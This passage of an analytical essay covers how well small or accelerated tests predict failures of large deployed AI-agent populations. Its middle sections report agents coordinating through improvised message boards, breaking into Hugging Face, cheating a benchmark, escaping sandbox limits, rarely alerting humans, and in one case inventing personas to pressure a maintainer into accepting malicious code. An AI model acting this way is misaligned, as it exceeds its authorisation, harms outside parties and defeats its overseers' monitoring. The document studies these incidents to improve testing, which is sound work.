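*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this by having agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. These breakdowns had no clear connection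 with when the context window filled up, so running out of space doesn't seem to explain them.

Newer models fail less dramatically. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five recent models each ran 20 simulated machines for 180 days, three times. All 15 runs made money, although only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than a simple program with fixed rules. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business's assets grew more slowly per day around the fifth month than around the first.

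Some mistakes also returned after the agent had corrected them. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units. It then corrected the error by sending all three units to one machine. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way.

The slower growth is weak evidence that the agents got worse. Shi and colleagues point out that weather, holidays and stock levels also changed over the 180 days. To tell whether the agent or its work has changed, a tester has to give the agent the same task at different ages.

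In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how accumulated memory affects agents' safety. They first had an email assistant work through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then heading for collapse. Its safety violations accumulated, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers then saved copies of the agents' memories at different points and tested each copy on the same set of requests. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory failed, the one without memory did not, and the unsafe content came from the stored material.

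By this measure, violations tended to rise as memories accumulated, with no attacker involved. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with details from another's records. The study's main set of requests came from cases that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so its rates are weak evidence of how often violations happen in ordinary use. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

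Rules can disappear from memory too. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that when agents summarise a long history, the summary may silently drop restrictions that the operator set for that job. If each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 summaries.

A fast simulation can reproduce many of these failures. One Vending-Bench agent got through 222 simulated days, and most runs took five to ten hours. If that run took ten hours, it was more than 500 times faster than real time. A tester can also make an agent summarise its history 100 times in an afternoon. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that the content of a memory mattered more than the order in which it arrived, so a tester may be able to load months of records at once.

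The simulation can't supply real content for those records. In Vending-Bench, another language model wrote the suppliers' emails. Shi and colleagues built their simulated customers from the sales records of 99 real machines, and the customers' total purchases almost exactly matched real sales in a later period. But the researchers set the customers' responses to price changes themselves and deliberately did not check them against real sales, so an agent that spends 180 days learning to set prices is learning about partly invented customers. Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, has since put agents in charge of real cafés, shops and radio stations. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, describes turning their operating histories into repeatable tests. That makes the content more realistic, but somebody has to run the real business first.

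### Training on other models' output

Copies can also affect later models through the text they publish, which outlasts them. Developers collect it with everything else on the internet and train the next model on it. If this continues for several generations, it can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) distinguished an early stage, in which models lose rare material, from a late stage, in which their output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

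Rare material disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a disease, and a developer trains a model on a random sample of 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, and the next model learns only from this model's output, the next model can't learn about the disease either. If some do, there is a similar risk of losing the disease in the next round, so most rare subjects disappear over many generations.

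*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studied this problem in medical text, where the rare cases may be the ones a doctor most needs to recognise. An ordinary test before release could easily miss the decline, because each new model differs little from the last and does well on common subjects.

The usual reply is that developers don't train only on AI output. In the example, if 250 of the 1,000 documents in each round are new ones written by people, the disease has a 22% chance of returning in any round after it has disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a threshold weight for new real data, above which training avoids collapse. It also shows that pooling real and artificial data without weighting them is never the best choice.

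Keeping old data also helps. *Position* (2025), which examines what researchers mean by model collapse, distinguishes replacing the data after each generation from adding to it. Replacing the data removes all the real data after one round. Adding to it still shrinks the share of real data towards zero, but this need not cause collapse. In some models, keeping that share constant is enough to prevent collapse but not necessary.

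*Context Collapse*, however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% artificial data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulating data does not make successive models better. These findings are compatible with the optimistic ones, because a model's errors can stay within a limit without shrinking. Mixing in real data seems to work well at preventing models from becoming useless, but less well at preventing stagnation.

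As the number of copies grows, people write a smaller share of the new text available for training. Suppose people publish a million documents a month and each copy publishes ten. People write 99.99% of the new documents if there are ten copies, but only about 9% if there are a million. Testing a single canary copy, however fast it runs, does not reveal this problem because nobody trains on what it writes. Testers can still reproduce the process in a laboratory by training several small models in succession, each partly on text from earlier ones, but they have to guess the future mix of human and AI text.

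### Delay and dose

More copies bring some of these failures forward and leave others where they were. The difference is whether a failure has to wait for a delay or a dose. With a delay, harm follows its cause after a fixed time. With a dose, harm begins once enough of the cause has accumulated. If *N* copies each contribute an amount *r* per day, the harm needs a total dose *D*, and it appears *T* days after the dose is complete, then

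time until harm = *D*/(*Nr*) + *T*.

Adding copies shortens the first term but not the second. Suppose model collapse requires 100 million AI-written documents, and developers then take six months to train a model on them. If each copy writes ten documents a month, a million copies produce enough in ten months, and the harm appears after 16 months. A hundred million copies produce enough in three days, but the harm still takes about six months to appear.

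RotaShield had both parts. The risk of intussusception was highest three to seven days after the first dose, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*. If clinics vaccinate 1,000 infants a day and one in 10,000 develops the condition, they vaccinate an infant who will develop it about every ten days. At 100,000 a day, they vaccinate about ten such infants on the first day, but those infants fall ill no sooner after their dose.

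More copies help only if the dose is shared. A million agents with separate memories each take as long as one agent to accumulate a year of records. Running each agent faster may help, if the records come from its own work:

| What the failure needs | Do more copies bring it sooner? | Does a faster clock bring it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| A rare event in any one copy | Yes | Only if the copy's own computing triggers it |
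| A build-up inside one copy | No, unless copies share a memory | Only if the copy's own work supplies it |
| A build-up in shared data | Yes | Only if the copies' output supplies it |
| A fixed delay in the outside world | No | No |

Testers can find out whether a failure depends on a delay or a shared dose by starting groups of different sizes on the same day. If the larger groups fail sooner, the failure depends on a shared dose. If all the groups fail at about the same time, it depends on a delay.

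A large population is especially dangerous when harm appears long after the fault that causes it, because faults accumulate before anyone sees the first harm. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million exposures and its harm appears 30 days later. A million copies with 100 exposures each per day would cause about 100 faults a day. By the time the first harm appeared, about 3,000 faults would have occurred, and stopping every copy at once would not prevent the harm from the rest. Ten copies would have had about a 3% chance of causing even one fault in the same month.

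## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but hundreds of them found one another and cooperated. The attack involved peers, a large population, real infrastructure and habits left over from training, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

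OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

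### From the first note to the alert

The agents all had access to an internal server that supplied them with software packages. It wasn't a messaging service, but they discovered that they could leave text on it for others to read. The main events were:

- **May 8:** An agent in training had a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete without the internet. It tried to get online through the server and failed, leaving a file behind.
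- **May 12:** Another agent left the first known note, asking for a file that it needed. Others began finding such notes the next day, and the server became an improvised message board.
- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet through the server. At about this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- **June 26–27:** Agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop.
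- **July 4–7:** The agents' heavy use brought the server down. OpenAI discovered the intrusion, installed a new server, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7.
- **July 8:** Agents created new message boards on the new server.
- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16.
- **July 19:** An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to stop the tests. They connected the agents with the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

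The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The July 19 alert came almost ten weeks after the first note.

### A mistake about the scoring

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which left many agents with an impossible task.

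Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they got their answers, so they didn't simply submit them. Most of their joint work went into finding ways to deceive this scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer.

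According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating. To predict their behaviour, a tester would have had to foresee this mistake as well as their willingness to cheat.

### What the agents could do together

About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

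Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones, even if it had run for a very long time. The clearest case is learning about the scoring process. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn from what happens next and try again. On the board, agents about to finish arranged to send information back to the others.

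Some agents also ran experiments that could end their own runs. One was reluctant because it had a very large budget left, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead. A lone agent has no one to make such a sacrifice for, so no test of one agent could have revealed this behaviour. The volunteers often gave up less than it seems, though, because many believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer too early.

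Agents also passed on work. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

This evidence is weaker on how much the cooperation achieved. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer in the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They also had no access to the research model, so they could not rerun it alone.

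Anderson mentions an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated group of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately that processed the same amount of text. Some of the board's apparent effect may therefore have come from the amount of computing. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where agents can combine discoveries and act before defenders respond. But the models in Anthropic's four incidents broke into real systems without help from peers, so cooperation isn't necessary for that kind of harm.

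Peers sometimes prevented harm. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. Such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

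### Many chances or a large group

Having more agents may have made a message board more likely just by giving more of them the chance to start one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. At least two boards appeared on July 8, and the agent that started the more popular one didn't know about the other. Suppose there were 20,000 agents and two of them had the idea independently, a rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a test with 100 agents would have had about a 1% chance of producing a board, and a test with 20,000 about an 86% chance.

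On this account, a board became more likely to appear as more agents ran. The true rate was probably higher than one in 10,000, because agents that found an existing board had no reason to invent another.

A second possibility is that, once a board existed, the attack still needed a large interacting group. The evidence for this is mixed. Only 53 agents had posted on the main board after three hours, but by then they had exchanged more than a thousand messages. A few agents made the decisive discoveries. One found the first way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and another was the first to run commands on them. Perhaps a dozen agents could have managed the break-in if those two were among them, although nobody could have known beforehand which dozen to choose.

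How quickly other agents joined looks more like a collective effect. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent showed that the first method worked. The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly.

Contagion is one explanation, but nobody can calculate a reproduction number from these figures, because the agents all read the same board and it is unknown which influenced which. They may also have responded separately to the same opportunity. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping peers or returning favours. An agent could have several reasons, and one justified continuing with the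 words "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators did not check the AI's labels carefully.

Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven of the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, possibly because the attack depended on having many agents or on the coordinators' leadership. But the remaining agents had also found nothing useful about the scorer, so they had less reason to continue.

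### Real infrastructure

In the real environment, agents in separate workspaces shared one server, and the message boards depended on this. If a tester had given each agent its own imitation server, the agents would have had no way to find one another. The agents also exploited flaws in the server's software that were unknown at the time. No one could have deliberately written those flaws into an imitation, but a tester could have reproduced them by running the same software on a closed network.

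Hugging Face would have been much harder to reproduce, because a tester would have needed to copy its production systems and everything on the public internet that the agents used to reach them. An imitation that convinced the agents could still have shown whether they would attack a company outside their task.

These agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task, unlike the Claude models that mistook real companies for part of an exercise. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. Such doubts led one agent to stay out of the attack but rarely changed what the others did. A more realistic setting would therefore probably not have deterred most of them.

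### What remained after the messages were gone

When OpenAI replaced the server on July 6, it erased the agents' old message board and unintentionally tested whether the attack depended on those messages. The first agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Some were communicating again by 17:00 the next day, so erasing the board had delayed them by less than a day.

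OpenAI reports that it trained the main research model while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe parts of the system outside the task also increased. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour because it produced the right result.

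So exposure had accumulated in the model's weights, where erasing files could not remove it. A canary made from an earlier version of the model might have behaved better than the version OpenAI tested in July.

OpenAI also trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and believes that agents first improvised channels by generalising from that training. The agent that left the first note on May 12 had no earlier note to learn from. The earlier board may therefore not have been the main influence, though familiarity with it may have made agents quicker to create another.

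On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator control. A fresh model with no experience of the board could have used the same files.

### Agents that were already cheating

Much of the misconduct began before the agents had any contact with each other. The spreadsheet agent of May 8 acted alone when it tried to get around its restrictions. In another training task, an agent assigned to recreate a hidden program instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. A developer could have seen this willingness to cheat by giving a single canary an impossible task and a few real tools.

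The agents that found the board were also unusual. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model has ever solved. OpenAI found that such tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to influence. Over 90% of this group joined the attack, but that doesn't mean 90% of ordinary agents would. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, about 6% used the main board and 3.5% joined the attack, and the percentages are lower if it launched more. But most of the other agents never found the board, so the fact that they didn't join doesn't show that they would have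 refused.

OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and the agents lacked the instructions that OpenAI's products give to models. In preliminary tests after the incident, using the products' instructions and supporting software reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold.

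This is strong evidence against assuming that customers' agents would have behaved the same way. It is less reassuring for a very large population. If the same hundredfold reduction applied to starting a message board, so that one agent in a million did it instead of one in 10,000, a million copies would still include one such agent on average. A lower rate of misconduct in single agents also doesn't show whether that agent's peers would follow it.

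### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Staff saw the message board and the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the attack, and investigators found that agents were using the server as both a message board and a route through the network. OpenAI later said that the leaders of incident response had not understood the board's significance when they replaced the server.

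Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It now monitors the reasoning of agents in training and testing, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the staff on call misunderstood the evidence or thought continuing was worth the risk.

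The incident is a poor example of a failure that no small test could have predicted, because there were early signs. Agents had already cheated, communicated and got onto the internet. Hundreds of them had not yet organised themselves to attack another company, but OpenAI had good reason to stop the tests even without foreseeing that.

### A smaller case in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cooperation between agents in a much smaller test. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

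In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

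An agent also left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI had not intended the runs to affect one another, but they shared the public internet, much as OpenAI's agents shared a server.

One offer in 43 runs makes it less likely that such contact requires tens of thousands of agents. The observed rate is about 2%, but a single case leaves the true rate very uncertain. The offer also shows that another company's agents can do this without any experience of OpenAI's message boards. But AISI saw nothing like the organised effort of 700 agents, so the larger population may have mattered more for the scale of cooperation than for starting it.

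The British case shares some complications with OpenAI's. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. Other agents went beyond theirs even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

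### Runs that would separate the causes

Researchers would need to repeat OpenAI's test on a closed network, with the same model, tasks and computing budget, and change one condition at a time. These comparisons would be especially useful:

| Comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| All agents share a server, or each has its own | The effect of contact between agents |
| Agents can use a live board, or only read a copy of its messages | The effect of active peers beyond the information they provide |
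| Researchers show the board to randomly chosen agents and hide it from the rest | The board's influence on agents that weren't already looking for ways to cheat |
| Groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, each with a board already in place | The effect of group size once someone has taken the rare first step |
| The outside company is a detailed replica or a crude imitation | The effect of a realistic environment |
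| The model trained with the early board present, or without it | The effect of earlier exposure to the board |
| Agents receive the research instructions or those used in OpenAI's products | The effect of the normal instructions on a whole group |

In the comparison of group sizes, giving each group a board removes the advantage that large groups have in producing the first one. If small groups then attack as often as large ones, group size mattered mainly because larger groups were more likely to produce a board.

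Researchers would have to count groups rather than agents, because agents that read the same board don't make independent decisions. The July incident is therefore a single observation, however many agents took part. If every group with a shared server attacked and no group without one did, three groups of each kind would still be too few to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, because a split that clean would happen by chance one time in ten. Four of each would be enough, since the probability would drop to about one in 35. A less clear-cut result would require many more groups, which would be expensive at 1,000 agents each.

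Researchers should also test agents that have both an impossible task and contact with peers, because it might take both to cause an attack.

Only OpenAI could run the most direct version of these experiments. After the incident, it deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. Outsiders can run the comparisons on other models, but those models did not train alongside the early message board, so their good behavior would not show that OpenAI's model would have behaved well too.

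## Predicting or simulating what a lone canary lacks

Repeating OpenAI's test on a closed network would require a replica of Hugging Face. A tester who can build one can run it as fast as the canary, and the same is true of simulated customers and peers. This is the strongest objection to the argument that running a canary faster can't give it outside exposure.

A tester might measure how a single agent responds to others and calculate from that what a population would do, or replace live users with recorded or simulated ones. The most ambitious approach is to simulate the whole deployment beforehand.

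### Calculating a population from one agent

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied how posts spread among 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few agents share a post at the start. Each agent that follows a sharer then sees how many of the accounts it follows support the post and decides whether to share it too. An agent that declines gets another chance each time another account it follows shares the post. The cascade ends when a round brings no new sharers.

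To predict the result, they needed measurements of only one agent:

1. Tell the agent that *m* of its *k* contacts support the post, ask it 200 times whether it will share, and record the proportion of yes answers, *f*(*m*, *k*). Repeat this for every *m* and for 147 values of *k*, the largest being 155.
2. Work out the chance that an agent has shared by the time *m* of its contacts have. Because the agent gets a new chance with each contact, this is *F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]. If the chances of a yes are 10%, 30% and 60% at the first three requests, *F* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75%.
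3. Put *F* into a mean-field equation for the network and solve it for the proportion of agents that end up sharing.

A simple case shows how the last step can reveal a tipping point. Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have. Let ρ be the proportion of agents that have the post at the start, and *q* the chance that a given contact ends up sharing it. A contact shares if it had the post at the start or if at least two of its other three contacts share, so

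*q* = ρ + (1 − ρ)(3*q*² − 2*q*³).

The cascade stops at the smallest solution. If 10% of agents start with the post, *q* is about 0.17 and 22% end up sharing it. Above a tipping point of 11.1%, the only solution is *q* = 1, so if 12% start with the post, everyone ends up sharing it.

Baumann and Starnini compared their predictions with full simulations on three kinds of network, usually with 100 runs at each of 12 starting proportions. The predictions matched closely, including the tipping points, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than expected. Some agreement was inevitable, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. The prompt was also identical in the measurement and the population, so no agent could have behaved differently because it recognised a test.

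The prediction failed when it left out the number of contacts. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 among 100 shared 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. A tester who recorded only the percentage of contacts who had shared, which was 20% in both cases, would have to average these rates. In a network where a few agents had very many contacts, the averaged response predicted large cascades from almost no initial sharers, whereas the measured response gave tipping points of about 4% to 13%.

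Averaging caused the opposite mistake for a post about gun rights on a sparse network. One sharer among three contacts persuaded an agent 82% of the time, but the averaged estimate was 45%, so the calculation failed to predict a cascade that reached about 73% of the agents once 1.6% had the post. Baumann and Starnini also prove that no correction based on the network alone can fix such errors, because the errors depend on how agents respond to the particular post.

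A lone canary can therefore reveal a collective failure, provided the tester knows which social conditions to show it. The measurement uses only the canary's own computing, so running the canary faster speeds up the measurement by the same factor. This is an exception to the rule that an isolated canary can't warn of failures that need a large population. The exception applies most clearly when agents make simple choices from information that the tester can write into a prompt. Agents that remember past meetings, have different personalities or read one another's arguments would need many more measurements.

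The method can also take more queries than running the whole population. The measurements took about two million queries per post, enough for more than 300 full runs on the most uneven network. The average agent there had about six contacts and considered the post at most once for each, so a full run needed no more than about 6,000 decisions. The measurements become worthwhile when a tester wants to examine many networks or a much larger population, since they can be reused without further queries. But the number of measurements grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, so covering agents with ten times as many contacts would take about 200 million queries.

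Itkin's method takes less computation because it replaces each agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of its decisions. If every agent reacts to the same public figure, such as the inflation rate, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* as the population *N* grows. If agents see different figures, the error can stop shrinking. Suppose agents work only for a wage above 9, and half are offered 8 and the other half 12. Half of them work, but a formula that uses the average wage of 10 predicts that they all do.

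Itkin found this effect in simulated households. When each household misread the economy in its own way, the error in predicting how many chose to work stayed at about 0.018 as the number of households increased from 100 to 3,200. Adding more copies to such a calculation would not make it more accurate.

### Groups that exchange arguments

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) predicted the behaviour of groups whose members wrote to one another. In most of their experiments, 32 agents with different expertise or personalities discussed a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent received messages from some agents labelled friendly and others labelled unfriendly.

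Their model is a version of the magnet formula that De Marzo and colleagues used to describe majority-following, but each agent has its own leaning, and friendly and unfriendly contacts carry different weights.

The fitted model predicted a group's next opinions from its current ones with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure that gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't. When it was given only the opening opinions, its accuracy over the eight rounds was 61% to 77%, compared with 53% to 65% for assuming that no agent would ever change its mind. The model also worked on a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 67% to 70% accuracy from the opening opinions.

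El and colleagues estimated the weights by watching groups, so these results don't show that a lone canary is enough. A tester would have to run some groups first and then extrapolate to larger ones. Going from 32 agents to 64 is also a small step compared with going to a million.

Even identical groups often ended differently, so no model could have predicted each one reliably. El and colleagues did better at predicting what share of groups would follow each pattern, such as reaching agreement or reversing an initial majority. On average, their predictions were off by about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. Such a forecast could help a developer running thousands of separate groups, but would be less useful to a developer running a single population of a million.

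### Replaying real conversations

Recorded messages can replace some live users. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had new ChatGPT models answer messages that users had sent to earlier ones. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the answers, used the counts as forecasts, and compared them with each new model's behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

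When the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right. Most of the replays' forecasts of the rate were within a factor of two to five.

However, simply assuming that nothing had changed since the last model was about as accurate on average for GPT-5.4, and the replays were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories. But they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

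The replays were most wrong about "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Old recordings of users were therefore a smaller problem than the imperfect copy of OpenAI's own system, and OpenAI's engineers can correct that copy.

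Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge trying to tell real records from simulated ones mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

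Replaying messages to an isolated canary can expose many faults. A fault that occurs once in a thousand customer messages won't show up in a canary that receives none. If a tester replays 10,000 suitable messages, the chance of seeing the fault is above 99.99%, and the canary can answer them as fast as its hardware allows. Models also seldom identify replays as tests. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% or more of traditional tests.

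But the replay stops after one answer, so nobody reacts to what the new model writes. Williams and colleagues tried continuing the conversations in preliminary experiments and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This suggests that a single answer is enough to forecast the misbehaviour they tracked. The result provides little evidence about dependence or growing delusions, because their graders looked for misbehaviour only in the final answer.

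### Simulated users

A test conversation can continue only if a person or a simulator replies to the agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 AI simulators play customers for the same agent in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so its failure rate was up to 39% lower with simulators than with people.

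The simulated customers made the work easier by supplying all the details at once and seldom showing anger. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to correct such differences. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

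Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 shopping tasks by how often an older agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The gap averaged 15 percentage points across all levels of difficulty. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck, since an agent that fails five times might succeed on a sixth attempt with the same simulated customer.

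The gap was 12 points for customers who spoke Standard American English and 20 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded less often. A simulated trial would thus be least informative about the people the agent served worst. The agent's success rate also ranged from 67% to 76% when only the model playing the customer changed.

A sycophancy test that uses simulated users needs them to react realistically to agreement and disagreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which an assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It responded mainly to whether the assistant seemed right, and sometimes pushed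 back even when the assistant had endorsed a claim made by the simulator's own character.

Real users push back less when an assistant agrees with them, which is one reason a model might learn to flatter. The Luna simulator does not push back less when the assistant agrees, so a rehearsal with it could miss that pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 simulated this better, but it pushed back about twice as often as people did, whether the assistant challenged or endorsed the user's view. Another AI labelled most of the replies, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement.

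Gains made with simulated users may also disappear with real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained an assistant on conversations with a model that role-played users. Its scores with that simulator rose, but people preferred it to the version before training only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points).

Better simulators will close some of these gaps. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to imitate users. It was the best simulator in the paper's comparison but still trailed real conversations by 28.2% on naturalness. It is also easier to check whether a simulator sounds natural than whether it reacts correctly over a year. A simulator can learn from recordings how people respond to existing systems, but there are no recordings of people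 who have spent a year with the new one.

### Rehearsing with every copy

A tester could run the whole population in a simulated world instead of calculating its behaviour. Rehearsing the first year of a million-copy deployment would take a million copy-years of computing. Running the copies faster would finish the rehearsal sooner but need proportionally more hardware, so the total computing wouldn't change.

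Let *N* be the number of copies, *T* the time that each must experience, and *H* the number of copies that the hardware can run at normal speed. Each copy runs at *H*/*N* times its normal speed, so

length of the rehearsal = *NT*/*H*.

For a million copies and one year of experience, this gives:

| Hardware, in copies at normal speed | Speed of each copy | Length of the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One thousandth of normal | 1,000 years |
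| 1 million | Normal | 1 year |
| 365 million | 365 times normal | 1 day |

The first row is the hardware that runs one canary at 1,000 times normal speed. The second is all the hardware the developer has bought for the deployment, and even with that, a rehearsal would take as long as the deployment itself. Finishing the rehearsal in one day would require 365 times as much hardware.

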